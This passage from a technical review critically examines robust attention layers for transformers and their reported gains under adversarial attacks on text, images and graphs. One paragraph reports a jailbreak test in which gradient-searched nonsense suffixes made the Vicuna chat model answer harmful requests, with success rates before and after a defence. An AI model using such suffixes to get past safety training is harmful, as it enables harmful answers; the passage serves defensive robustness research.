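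The weighted median resists corrupted tokens only while they hold less than half of the attention weight. In the earlier example of an altered patch, the attacker's key drew 94% of a token's weight, so the weighted median would be the attacker's value. A robust estimate therefore helps against extreme values but not against a key that captures most of the attention. It can also discard an unusual but important value, such as that of a decisive "not".

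### Penalties and reweighting in ProTransformer

Hou and colleagues replace the squared distance with penalties that grow more slowly. The new layer starts from the ordinary attention output and improves it in steps. At each step, it gives every token a factor wⱼ that depends on how far the token's value is from the current estimate, and then computes a new average:

z ← Σⱼ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

The table shows the factors for a value at distance d, leaving out constants that cancel. The last column gives the estimate that the steps converge to for the values 1, 1, 1 and 100.

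| Penalty | Factor | Treatment of distant values | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | Full weight, as in ordinary attention | 25.75 |
| L1 | 1/d | Less weight with distance | 1 |
| Huber | min(1, δ/d) | Less weight beyond δ | 1.33 (δ = 1) |
| MCP (minimax concave penalty) | max(1/d − 1/γ, 0) | No weight beyond γ | 1 (γ = 50) |

With the L1 penalty, the first estimate of 25.75 is 24.75 away from each of the three values of 1 and 74.25 away from the value of 100. Each 1 therefore gets three times the factor of the 100, and the new estimate is (3 + 3 + 3 + 100)/10 = 10.9. The next two steps give 4.5 and 2.2. Hou and colleagues prove that no step raises the total penalty, and they use three steps by default.

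With γ = 50, MCP reaches 1 in a single step because the value 100 is too far from 25.75 to receive any weight. With the default γ = 4, all four values are more than 4 away from 25.75, so every factor is zero and the formula gives no result. The threshold γ therefore has to suit the scale of the values.

When the tokens disagree, a robust estimate can be more sensitive than an average to small changes in the scores. With values of 0 and 100 and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the average is 49, and three L1 steps give 46. If a small change in the scores swaps the weights, the average rises by 2, to 51, but the L1 estimate rises by 8, to 54. The exact median would jump from 0 to 100.

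The layer can replace ordinary attention in a trained model without further training. With three steps, it raised BERT's running time on news items from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

### Results on altered text

On AG News, Hou and colleagues compared their layer with several defences that require training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TextBugger alters characters and words, and PWWS replaces words with synonyms.

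| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 |
| BERT with L1 | 94.2 | 23.8 | 43.8 | 46.5 |
| BERT with Huber | 94.2 | 24.2 | 43.7 | 48.4 |
| BERT with MCP | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT with FreeLB | 94.2 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 57.0 |
| BERT trained on the same attack | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
| The same, with MCP | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 68.8 |

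MCP did about as well as FreeLB, the adversarial training method described earlier, and adding it to a model trained on the attack helped further. These gains are fairly credible because TextFooler searched for errors in each model separately, using an average of 335 queries per text for BERT and 377 for BERT with MCP. The score of 39.2% slightly overstates performance at the default setting, since Hou and colleagues' comparison of settings lists that score for five steps and 37.8% for the default three.

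The benefit also depends on the model. Under TextFooler, MCP raised ALBERT's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.9% but RoBERTa's only from 13.0% to 24.4%. In LLaMA, a much larger language model, L1 and MCP lowered accuracy on unaltered text too much. Huber worked better in LLaMA, probably because it treats nearby values exactly as ordinary attention does.

A test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, shows how much the choice of attack matters. A gradient search found a meaningless suffix to add to each request. Suffixes made against the original Vicuna, a chat model, succeeded 91.8% of the time on that model. The same suffixes succeeded 21.8% of the time when Vicuna had a Huber layer with δ = 0.3, and 1.8% with δ = 0.1.

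When the attack searched for suffixes against the modified model itself, most of this protection disappeared. After 20 attack queries, it succeeded 78.6% of the time with δ = 0.3, compared with 87.4% for the original model. The 1.8% result may also reflect a general loss of accuracy. With such a small δ, Huber is close to L1, which had damaged LLaMA's accuracy, and a model that answers badly in general also gives fewer harmful answers.

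### Results on images

The gains look far larger on images. Hou and colleagues put the MCP layer into a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several settings.

| Attention | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 34.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| MCP, 3 steps, γ = 2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| MCP, 3 steps, γ = 4 | 95.8 | 65.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
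| MCP, 6 steps, γ = 4 | 92.6 | 77.4 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| MCP, 9 steps, γ = 4 | 90.8 | 75.6 | 48.1 | 33.2 |

Hou and colleagues summarise these results as 98.4% clean accuracy and 77.4%, 48.1% and 33.4% under attack, but each figure is the best for its attack budget and comes from a different setting. The settings that did best under attack lost six to eight points of clean accuracy.

An accuracy of 33% at 8/255 would be remarkable for a model without adversarial training. A ViT-B with adversarial training scored about 49% at the same perturbation size under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Gradient masking could account for part of the gain, because both attacks that Hou and colleagues ran on images, FGSM and PGD, follow gradients, and MCP interferes with gradients. Once a value is more than γ away, small changes to it no longer affect the output, so the gradient contains no information about how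 to bring it back within range. The layer also solves a small optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, which RobustBench's rules do not allow. An attack that works without gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a useful check.

An experiment on graphs provides better evidence for the principle. Hou and colleagues used an attention network to classify papers in a citation network and adapted the attack to the defended model. At the largest attack budget, accuracy was 66.5% with the robust layer and 56.7% without it. Without an attack, accuracy was also slightly higher with the robust layer (84.6% against 83.5%).

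### Attention as density estimation

Han, Ren and colleagues (2023) also borrow from robust statistics, in *Designing Robust Transformers Using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, but they apply it to the keys as well as the values. Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, explain the underlying view of attention as kernel regression. The keys are points at which the layer has a noisy measurement of an unknown function, the values are the measurements, and the query is the point at which the layer estimates the function. The estimator weights each value by

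exp(−‖q − k‖²/(2σ²))

Expanding the squared distance gives exp(q·k/σ²) times two factors, one that depends only on the query and one that depends only on the key's length. The query's factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total. If all keys have the same length, the other factor cancels too, and setting σ² to √d gives ordinary attention. L2 attention, described earlier, computes its weights from the distance instead of the dot product.

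This estimator uses two densities, one for the keys alone and one for keys and values together. Each token adds a small bump to both, and a corrupted token adds its bumps in the wrong place. Han and colleagues use density estimates that reduce the influence of such tokens. One version uses median of means, which splits data into groups, makes an estimate from each group and takes the median of those estimates. If the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 form three pairs, the means of the pairs are 1, 1 and 50.5, and their median is 1.

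Attention can also be understood through principal components, the directions in which data vary most. Nielsen and colleagues cite a result that self-attention projects its queries onto the principal components of the keys. A single extreme key can pull these directions towards itself. Robust principal component analysis separates a few large errors from the regular pattern in the data. Teo and Nguyen use it to build an attention layer for contaminated inputs.

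### Changing how queries and keys are compared

Elliptical attention, the method of Nielsen and colleagues, gives some entries of the query and key vectors more influence than others. It computes

softmax(QMKᵀ/√d)V

where M is a diagonal matrix with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry. To find these numbers, the layer measures how much each entry of the value vectors changes on average from one layer to the next and divides by the largest change. If the first entry changes by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, the numbers are 1 and 0.125. Raising the second entry of a key by 1 then changes its dot product with the query (1, 1) by 0.125 instead of 1. The method adds no learned parameters.

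Nielsen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the output changes when noise alters a query. The bound is lower than the one for ordinary attention because no entry of M exceeds 1. However, it covers only changes to the query, whereas a corrupted token also changes a key and a value. The comparison also assumes that both formulas use the same keys, but training could enlarge the key weights to make up for the small entries of M. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of M is prone to noise.

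Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, change the length of the keys instead. Their formula is

softmax(QK̄ᵀ)V

where K̄ contains the keys, each scaled to length 1. A key can then no longer attract attention by being long. The queries keep their lengths, so each token can still decide how sharply to focus.

In the earlier patch example, the first token's query was (2, 1, 0, 0), and the altered key (4, 0, 0, 0) received 94% of that token's attention. QUEST shortens the altered key to (1, 0, 0, 0), which lowers its score from 4 to 2 and its share of the attention to 67%. An even longer altered key would get the same share, because QUEST would shorten it to the same length. But the altered key still gets most of the attention because it points in a direction that all the queries share.

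QUEST does not give attention a global Lipschitz constant either. The queries can still be arbitrarily long, and dividing each key by its length causes the same problem as in LipsFormer when that length is near zero.

Govindarajan and colleagues argue that long keys also make models rely on misleading patterns. They built a task in which a shortcut gives the right answer in about half of the training examples, while a harder rule always works. QUEST learned the harder rule in 58% of runs across many training settings. Variants that normalise both queries and keys almost never learned it, but the task puts them at a disadvantage because vector length is one of the clues.

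They also compared these variants on ImageNet-C, the test for natural corruption. All the models in the table are small DeiTs trained for 300 epochs. Lower corruption error is better.

| Attention | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6 | 55.7 |
| QUEST (keys normalised) | 73.4 | 55.0 |
| Queries normalised | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| Both normalised, one learned scale per head | 72.5 | 56.4 |
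| Both normalised, one learned scale per vector entry | 71.6 | 57.4 |

Cosine attention normalises both the query and the key, so the score depends on the angle between them. It did slightly worse than standard attention. QUEST did slightly better than standard attention, but its clean accuracy was also higher, so it may simply be a better classifier. In larger models trained with the same recipe, QUEST lowered the corruption error by 0.2 to 1.6 points compared with standard attention.

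### Shared tests of the new formulas

Nielsen and colleagues tested several attention formulas in a DeiT model with 5.7 million parameters on ImageNet, and Govindarajan and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the same code. The models had no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The stated perturbation budget for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack is 1/255.

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
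|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nielsen and colleagues* | | | | | |
| Standard | 72.2 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 48.3 | 26.1 |
| Median of means | 71.9 | 55.8 | 43.8 | 49.4 | Not given |
| Elliptical | 72.4 | 54.6 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 27.5 |
| *Govindarajan and colleagues* | | | | | |
| Standard | 72.5 | 54.2 | 43.7 | 47.2 | 26.6 |
| QUEST | 73.3 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 27.3 |
| Elliptical | 71.5 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 58.0 | 27.4 |
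| Elliptical and QUEST | 72.5 | 56.4 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 28.5 |

The largest gains appeared under SPSA, which was probably the weakest attack. Nielsen and colleagues give its budget as 1/255 of the brightness range, but Govindarajan and colleagues give 0.1, about 25 times as much. If 0.1 is correct, SPSA found fewer errors than AutoAttack despite having a far larger budget, so its search must have been poor.

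Under AutoAttack, no formula gained more than two points of accuracy on this model. QUEST gained 0.7 points, about the same as its gain in clean accuracy. QUEST gained more on a ViT-S, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.0%, compared with 38.2% for standard attention, while clean accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. Adding elliptical attention to FAN, a transformer designed to withstand corruption, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.3% to 34.5%.

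The AutoAttack scores are also surprisingly high. Bai and colleagues measured 22.1% for DeiT-S, a larger model, at about a quarter of this budget. The code may have applied the budget after rescaling the pixel values, which would make the real budget smaller. The ranking within each set of tests could still be valid, but the scores are not comparable with those in other papers.

The results on text depend even more on which test is used. Nielsen and colleagues trained language models with 44 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and replaced 2.5% of the test words with "AAA". They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Standard attention scored 74.6, median of means 52.1 and elliptical attention 52.6.

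When Govindarajan and colleagues followed the same set-up, standard attention scored 46.4, better than any of the robust methods in the first test. Perplexity on clean text was almost the same in both studies (34.3 and 34.1), so the difference probably comes from how each study altered or scored the text. The reported gain of about 22 points may therefore be an unreliable estimate of how much the robust formulas help. QUEST scored 46.3, almost the same as standard attention.

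### Differential attention

Ye and colleagues (2025) designed differential attention to remove attention to irrelevant tokens. The layer computes two attention maps, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

(A₁ − λA₂)V

The number λ is learned and usually starts at 0.8. Suppose A₁ gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and A₂ gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With λ at 0.8, A₁ − λA₂ gives weights of 0.28, −0.04 and −0.04, so the layer nearly ignores the second and third tokens. But because weights can be negative, the output is no longer an average and can fall outside the range of the values.

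Subtraction cancels a disturbance only if it affects both maps in the same way. If noise raises a weight by 0.05 in both, the difference changes by 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.01. If an attacker raises the weight by 0.05 in A₁ and lowers it by 0.05 in A₂, the difference changes by 0.09, or 1.8 times the change in A₁ alone. Takahashi and colleagues give the general formula. If g₁ and g₂ are the lengths of the two maps' gradients and θ is the angle between them, the squared length of the combined gradient is

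g₁² + λ²g₂² − 2λg₁g₂ cos θ

If the two gradients are equally long and λ = 0.8, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as g₁ when they point the same way, 1.28 times when they are at right angles and 1.8 times when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposed gradients, because the two maps must respond differently to the same regions for the subtraction to sharpen attention. They often found opposed gradients in trained models.

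The factor of 1.8 compares differential attention with one of its own maps, not with a standard layer. If A₁ is only half as sensitive as the map of a standard transformer, the combined layer is 0.9 times as sensitive as the standard one. Only measurement can therefore show whether differential attention is more fragile in practice.

Takahashi and colleagues tested single-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that attacks succeeded more often against differential attention than against standard attention. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. The table shows PGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 for different starting values of λ, with a budget of 1/255.

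| Starting λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 40.7 | 67.7 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 49.6 | 41.6 |

The rise up to 0.8 fits the theory, but the fall afterwards does not, because the formula predicts greater sensitivity for larger λ when the gradients are opposed. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the layer subtracts too much beyond that point. Training also changes λ and the two maps, so the starting value does not determine the final sensitivity.

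### How depth changes the result

On the CIFAR datasets, the ranking reversed in deeper models when the attack was small. Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 1 to 12 layers. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, attacks succeeded less often against models with more differential layers, and the deep ones were more robust than their standard counterparts. At 4/255, attacks succeeded at a high rate against both types.

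Takahashi and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise cancellation that accumulates over the layers. In their model, each layer multiplies a disturbance by the layer's Lipschitz constant and by a cancellation factor below 1. Accumulation alone cannot produce a reversal, which requires the multipliers to vary with depth. If every differential layer multiplied a disturbance by 0.9 and every standard layer by 1.1, the disturbance would be smaller under differential attention at every depth, including the first layer.

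The reversal did not appear in a test with four-layer models on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet. The table gives the success rates of PGD attacks in per cent.

| Attention | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Patch 4 pixels wide | Patch 8 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.7 | 23.1 | 38.6 | 64.9 | 40.7 | 61.4 |
| Differential | 23.6 | 28.2 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 64.7 |

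Differential attention was weaker at the two smallest budgets, where the CIFAR results suggest it should be stronger, and slightly stronger at the largest. It was also weaker against both patches. Adding layers therefore does not reliably remove the extra fragility found in single-layer models.

Adversarial training reduced the fragility but substantially lowered clean accuracy. For the single-layer CIFAR-10 model, training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered the attack success rate at that budget from 85.0% to 43.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 73.8%. Takahashi and colleagues did not test natural noise, the kind of disturbance that subtraction is most likely to cancel.

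## What does feedback control add to self-attention?

Feedback control has given self-attention small gains in accuracy but no guarantee against attacks. PIDformer, by Nguyen and colleagues, feeds the first layer's values back into later layers. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point on clean images and by three to five points under two gradient-based attacks. Its stability theory treats the attention weights as fixed, but small input changes affect attention mainly by changing those weights. A second approach corrects a trained network's hidden states as it runs. Its largest reported gains were against attacks that were not adapted to the correction.

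### Feedback and guaranteed bounds

Control theory is the study of how to keep a changing system close to a desired condition. The system's state is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, the reference is the value the state should have, and a disturbance is an outside influence on the state. In a heated room, the state is the temperature, the reference is the thermostat setting, and an open window causes a disturbance. A controller uses feedback if it measures the state and reacts to the difference from the reference. Control without feedback, such as running a heater on a fixed timer, is called open-loop control.

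In a neural network, layers take the place of time steps, and the hidden vectors at a layer are the state. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary training as designing an open-loop controller. Training sets the weights in advance, and the finished network does not correct them when a hidden state looks unusual.

In the strict sense, robust control guarantees a limit on the effect of the worst possible disturbance. One standard form is H∞ ("H-infinity") control, which limits the gain, the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the disturbance's size, both measured over all time. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) requires the gain to stay below a chosen number γ when disturbances are present, and the state to return to equilibrium exponentially fast when they are absent.

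For example, suppose a state x with disturbance w follows dx/dt = −x + w. A constant disturbance of 1 eventually moves x to 1, and the gain is 1. Adding feedback of −3x gives dx/dt = −4x + w. The same disturbance now moves x to only 0.25, and no disturbance can produce a gain above 0.25. The gain resembles a Lipschitz constant, so it would rule out classification errors only when combined with a margin.

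### Stability results for attention

Control theorists often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls until the system reaches equilibrium. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) explains why this is difficult for attention. No general method exists for finding such a function, and it is unclear whether the approach can handle realistic attention, with separate layers and normalisation. Experiments have also found attention states that oscillate rather than settle. The paper therefore studies the Jacobian of each update instead.

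*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) applies Jacobian analysis to states in which all tokens have the same vector. Under its assumptions, one such state is stable, the one in which every token points along the principal eigenvector of the value matrix. If a small disturbance moves the tokens apart, they become identical again. But rank collapse produces identical tokens, so this kind of stability removes useful differences between tokens along with the disturbance.

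Another approach is to prove contraction, which means that any two paths of the system move closer together over time. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) derives a contraction coefficient for attention, but attention contracts only if this coefficient is below 1. Its formula has the same form as the bound from Vuckovic and colleagues that came to 2.4 billion in the earlier example.

*Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) comes closer to the strict meaning of robust control. It uses a transformer to set the cost parameters of a controller for a physical system, and it analyses when the transformer block dampens noise in its observations. The analysis assumes each entry of the observations is at most 1/D in size, where D is the number of features. It does not cover image or text classifiers under attack.

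*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) also uses terms from robust control. It treats a shift in the training data's distribution as the disturbance, and one of its theorems relates the solutions of the robust training problem to those of ordinary training.

PIDformer and the run-time corrections described below are not robust control in the strict sense, because neither has a proven limit on how much a permitted change to the pixels or words can alter a complete transformer's output.

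### Layers as time steps

Nguyen and colleagues start from a differential equation for the tokens' values:

dV/dt = KV − V

V contains the values of all tokens, and K is the attention map, whose rows each sum to one. The equation moves each token's value towards its own weighted average of all values. Following it for a time step of length 1 gives approximately V + (KV − V) = KV, which is the ordinary attention output, so each layer corresponds to one time step.

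The correspondence is loose because it treats the attention output of one layer as the values of the next, whereas a real transformer first applies a residual connection, normalisation, a feed-forward layer and a new value matrix. Nguyen and colleagues also keep K the same in every layer for their proofs. They justify this with earlier evidence that attention maps in deep transformers stay similar after the first few layers.

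With a fixed K, repeated averaging leads to rank collapse. Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 20, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. After one layer the values are 13 and 17, after two they are 14.2 and 15.8, and they keep approaching 15. When K is symmetric, as here, the differential equation describes gradient descent on the squared differences between tokens. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the tokens also become alike when K is not symmetric.

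They also argue that the equation makes attention sensitive to noise, because the final state depends on the initial values and any perturbation of the input therefore changes the output. But every useful model's output depends on its input. The relevant question is whether the perturbation grows, and in this equation it can't. The solution multiplies the initial values by the matrix

exp(t(K − I)) = e⁻ᵗ (I + tK + t²K²/2 + t³K³/6 + …)

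Every power of K has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. The factors in front of the powers, including e⁻ᵗ, also sum to one. The whole matrix therefore has the same two properties as the powers, so each later value is a weighted average of the initial values. If no initial value changes by more than 0.1, no later value can change by more than 0.1.

The analysis shows that when the attention weights are fixed, the output changes by no more than the largest change in any value. The strong reactions described earlier came from changes in the weights, which a model with a fixed K leaves out.

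### The three feedback terms

PIDformer adds a PID controller, a common type in industry, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The reference is F = βV⁰, where V⁰ contains the first layer's values and β is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. With the error E = F − V, the equation becomes

dV/dt = KV − V + λ_P E + λ_I ∫E dt + λ_D dE/dt

The proportional term pulls V towards the reference, more strongly the further V is from it. The integral term adds up past errors, so even a small error produces a strong correction if it persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The coefficients λ_P, λ_I and λ_D set the strength of each term.

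With time steps of length 1, this gives the formula for a PIDformer layer. The output for token i in layer ℓ is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ + λ_P eᵢ(ℓ) + λ_I (eᵢ(1) + … + eᵢ(ℓ)) + λ_D (eᵢ(ℓ) − eᵢ(ℓ − 1))

where aᵢⱼ are the attention weights, vⱼ are the current values and eᵢ(ℓ) is the token's error in layer ℓ. The paper's definition of the layer leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1, but the ImageNet experiment lists β = 0.1, with strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05.

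With these settings, suppose a token's value is 10 in the first layer, 6 in the next and 4 in the one after that. The reference is 1, so the last two errors are −5 and −3. If the attention average is now 5, the output is 5 − 2.4 − 4 + 0.1 = −1.3. Ordinary attention keeps its output within the range of the values, but the feedback can push it outside.

Nguyen and colleagues also relate the terms to optimisation methods. When K is symmetric, the proportional term turns the process into gradient descent on two goals, making tokens similar and keeping them near the reference. Adding the integral term gives an update like that of Bregman iteration, which repeatedly adds accumulated errors back into the problem. This explains how feedback preserves detail, but the preserved detail may still include noise.

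### Does the feedback remove disturbances?

The proportional term prevents rank collapse in the simplified model. With a strength of 0.8 and β = 1, the example values of 10 and 20 settle at about 12.1 and 17.9 instead of both reaching 15.

Its effect on perturbations is less useful. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if no initial value changes by more than ε, no final value changes by more than βε, and conclude that a small enough β makes the effect of a perturbation as small as desired. However, β scales the signal by the same factor. With β = 0.1, the two final values are 1.21 and 1.79, so the difference between the tokens is also a tenth as large. The perturbation remains just as large relative to that difference, and a later normalisation can restore both to their previous size. In their image segmentation experiment, β was 1, so the bound is the same as for attention without feedback.

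The derivative term leaves the final state unchanged and slows all movement towards it by a factor of 1 + λ_D. With the ImageNet setting of λ_D = 0.05, movement is only about 5% slower.

The analysis of the full controller contains an error. To remove the integral, Nguyen and colleagues take the derivative of both sides of the equation. Since F is constant, this should give

(1 + λ_D) V″ = (K − (1 + λ_P)I) V′ + λ_I (F − V)

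The last term of the published equation is −λ_I V, which omits the reference F. Without F, V settles at zero for every input, so the image is lost along with any perturbation. With F restored, V settles at F, the scaled values of the first layer. Any perturbation of those values remains in the same proportion to the signal, and attention no longer affects the result.

The proof that the system settles still holds after this correction, because a constant reference does not affect whether the state converges. But the proof covers continuous time, and a system that converges in continuous time may not converge when it moves in discrete steps. If dx/dt = −3x, for example, x shrinks to zero, but a step of length 1 turns x into x − 3x = −2x, doubling its size each time. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that a residual network can follow its differential equation closely when it has many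 layers and each takes a small step, such as one divided by the number of layers, whereas PIDformer's derivation uses steps of length 1 throughout.

With the ImageNet settings, steps of this length can make a disturbance grow. Suppose every token attends equally to all tokens, and a disturbance in one layer raises one token's value by 1 and lowers another's by 1, without changing the reference. Ordinary attention would average the two changes to zero in the next layer. With the PIDformer formula, the first token's deviation of 1 instead becomes −1.35, then 1.37, −1.75 and 1.91 in the following layers, because each correction overshoots. The learned weights and normalisation of a real PIDformer may well prevent this growth, but the stability proof doesn't apply to its layers.

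### Results on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues compared PIDformer with standard attention in DeiT-tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it shows corruption error (lower is better). Sparse ℓ1 descent is a gradient-based attack that changes relatively few pixel values. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings of objects.

| Test | Standard attention | PIDformer |
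|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.17 | 73.13 |
| FGSM | 33.64 | 38.52 |
| PGD | 12.02 | 15.08 |
| SPSA | 65.75 | 67.98 |
| Sparse ℓ1 descent | 69.32 | 70.84 |
| Added noise | 69.20 | 70.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.90 | 8.82 |
| ImageNet-R | 32.83 | 34.89 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 71.20 | 68.41 |

PIDformer did better than standard attention on every test, but part of the gain comes from better classification in general. Its error on clean images was 3.4% lower, and its corruption error was 3.9% lower. The gain under added noise was 0.7 points larger than on clean images.

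The gains under gradient-based attacks are harder to explain this way. Standard attention keeps 17% of its clean accuracy under PGD and 47% under FGSM, while PIDformer keeps 21% and 53%. PIDformer also outperformed standard attention when Nguyen and colleagues varied the perturbation budget of both attacks.

However, the attacks may have missed many errors. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, and PGD took 20 steps with a listed step size of 0.15. If that means 0.15/255 and the attack starts from the unaltered image, a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all 20 steps. The standard model's 12% accuracy also looks high, since Bai and colleagues measured 0.0% for the larger DeiT-S under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on PIDformer.

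They also did not test the three feedback terms separately or report how much the results varied between training runs, so it is unclear whether the integral and derivative terms contribute anything. Feedback gives each later layer direct access to the first layer's values, and a plain connection from the first layer to the later ones might have the same effect. Comparing the two would show whether the controller itself matters.

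The evidence that feedback counteracts rank collapse is better. Across 1,000 ImageNet test images, the token vectors in PIDformer were less similar to each other than those in standard DeiT, especially in the later layers. This could explain PIDformer's higher accuracy on clean images. PIDformer also improved image segmentation and lowered test perplexity on Wikipedia text from 34.29 to 33.45, but neither experiment tested it on altered inputs.

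### Correcting hidden states at run time

PIDformer takes its reference from the same input that an attacker has altered, so the disturbance is already part of the reference. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, take the reference from clean training data instead. They leave a trained network's parameters alone and add a correction uₜ to its hidden state xₜ before each layer Fₜ:

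xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ)

The correct label is unknown when the network classifies a new image, so the controller cannot aim for the right answer directly. It relies on the assumption that clean images produce hidden states near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, learns this surface from clean images. The difference between a hidden state and its reconstruction serves as the error. The controller then minimises

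½ (distance of xₜ + uₜ from the surface)² + (c/2) ‖uₜ‖²

summed over all layers, where c discourages large corrections.

In a simple case, the surface is the horizontal axis of a plane, the clean state is (3, 0), and an attack moves it to (3.1, 0.5). With c = 0.25, the best correction for this layer alone multiplies the vertical error by c/(1 + c) = 0.2, which reduces it from 0.5 to 0.1. The horizontal error of 0.1 remains, because (3.1, 0) is also on the surface and the controller can't distinguish it from a clean state.

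Chen and colleagues prove the same for a chain of linear layers that preserve lengths. Each correction shrinks the part of the perturbation that points away from the surface and leaves the part along the surface unchanged. Their bound for nonlinear networks holds only if the perturbation is small enough, and it contains products over the layers that can become very large. The bound limits the error in the hidden states but does not by itself guarantee the predicted class.

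The correction can help most when the surface has few dimensions. For a linear classifier with a random boundary, Chen and colleagues show that the correction makes the smallest harmful perturbation at least √(d/r) times as large on average, where r is the surface's dimension and d is the dimension of the full space. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so if clean images filled only 30 dimensions, this factor would be about ten. This assumes that the autoencoder has found the right surface.

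The controller finds the corrections by running the network forwards and backwards several times for each image. During each backward pass, it adjusts a layer's correction several times before moving to the previous layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding the controller. The attacked images come from AutoAttack, with a maximum perturbation of 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

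| Network and training | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.7 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 82.4 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 66.6 |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-100, adversarial | 57.3 | 56.9 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| EfficientNet-b0, Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 57.7 | 59.9 | 0.2 | 46.1 |

The controller appears to make an ordinary ResNet-18 more robust than adversarial training does, but the comparison is unequal because the attacker had full access to the network and did not know about the controller. The adversarial images were made to defeat the original network, like the reused texts in the InfoBERT tests. An attacker who knew about the controller could look for changes along the surface or exploit errors in the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues leave attacks on the controlled model to an appendix.

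The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. With a less suitable one, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 83.0% on clean images and 40.3% on attacked ones, compared with 92.8% and 63.9% in the main experiment. None of these experiments used a transformer.

### Feedback in language transformers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, extend the method to pretrained language transformers. They argue that the earlier controller is too slow for large models and amounts to proportional control, because it reacts only to the current error. The new controller measures three distances at each layer. The first is the distance of the current state from its usual surface, the second uses the sum of all states so far (the integral term), and the third uses the change since the previous layer (the derivative term).

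To avoid repeated passes through the model, the controller treats each transformer block as a linear operation that preserves vector lengths. The best correction then has an explicit formula, and using all three terms takes about as much computation as using one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may not match practical models. It can be badly wrong for self-attention when a small disturbance changes which tokens a given token attends to.

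They report that the controller makes pretrained language models, including those already trained for robustness, more robust to a range of perturbations. This is direct evidence that run-time feedback can help transformers. But their theoretical analysis covers only a simplified setting, so it does not guarantee robustness for the full model.

Choosing a reference is also harder for text. A rare but valid sentence can produce hidden states far from those of the training texts, and a controller that pulls them back could remove the unusual part of the meaning. A replacement word that is common in the training data may produce states close to the surface even if it changes the model's answer, so the controller would correct very little.

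## What does optimal control add to transformer training?

Optimal control adds a penalty to transformer training on how fast hidden states move through the network. In the OT-Transformer, the main model built on this idea, the penalty prevents some training failures and slightly improves accuracy. A theorem bounds how strongly an ideal version of the model can react to changes in its input, but its proof assumes the model can use the correct answer, which a real classifier doesn't have. The model reportedly also performs better under random noise, but it was not tested against adversarial attacks.

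### Training as a control problem

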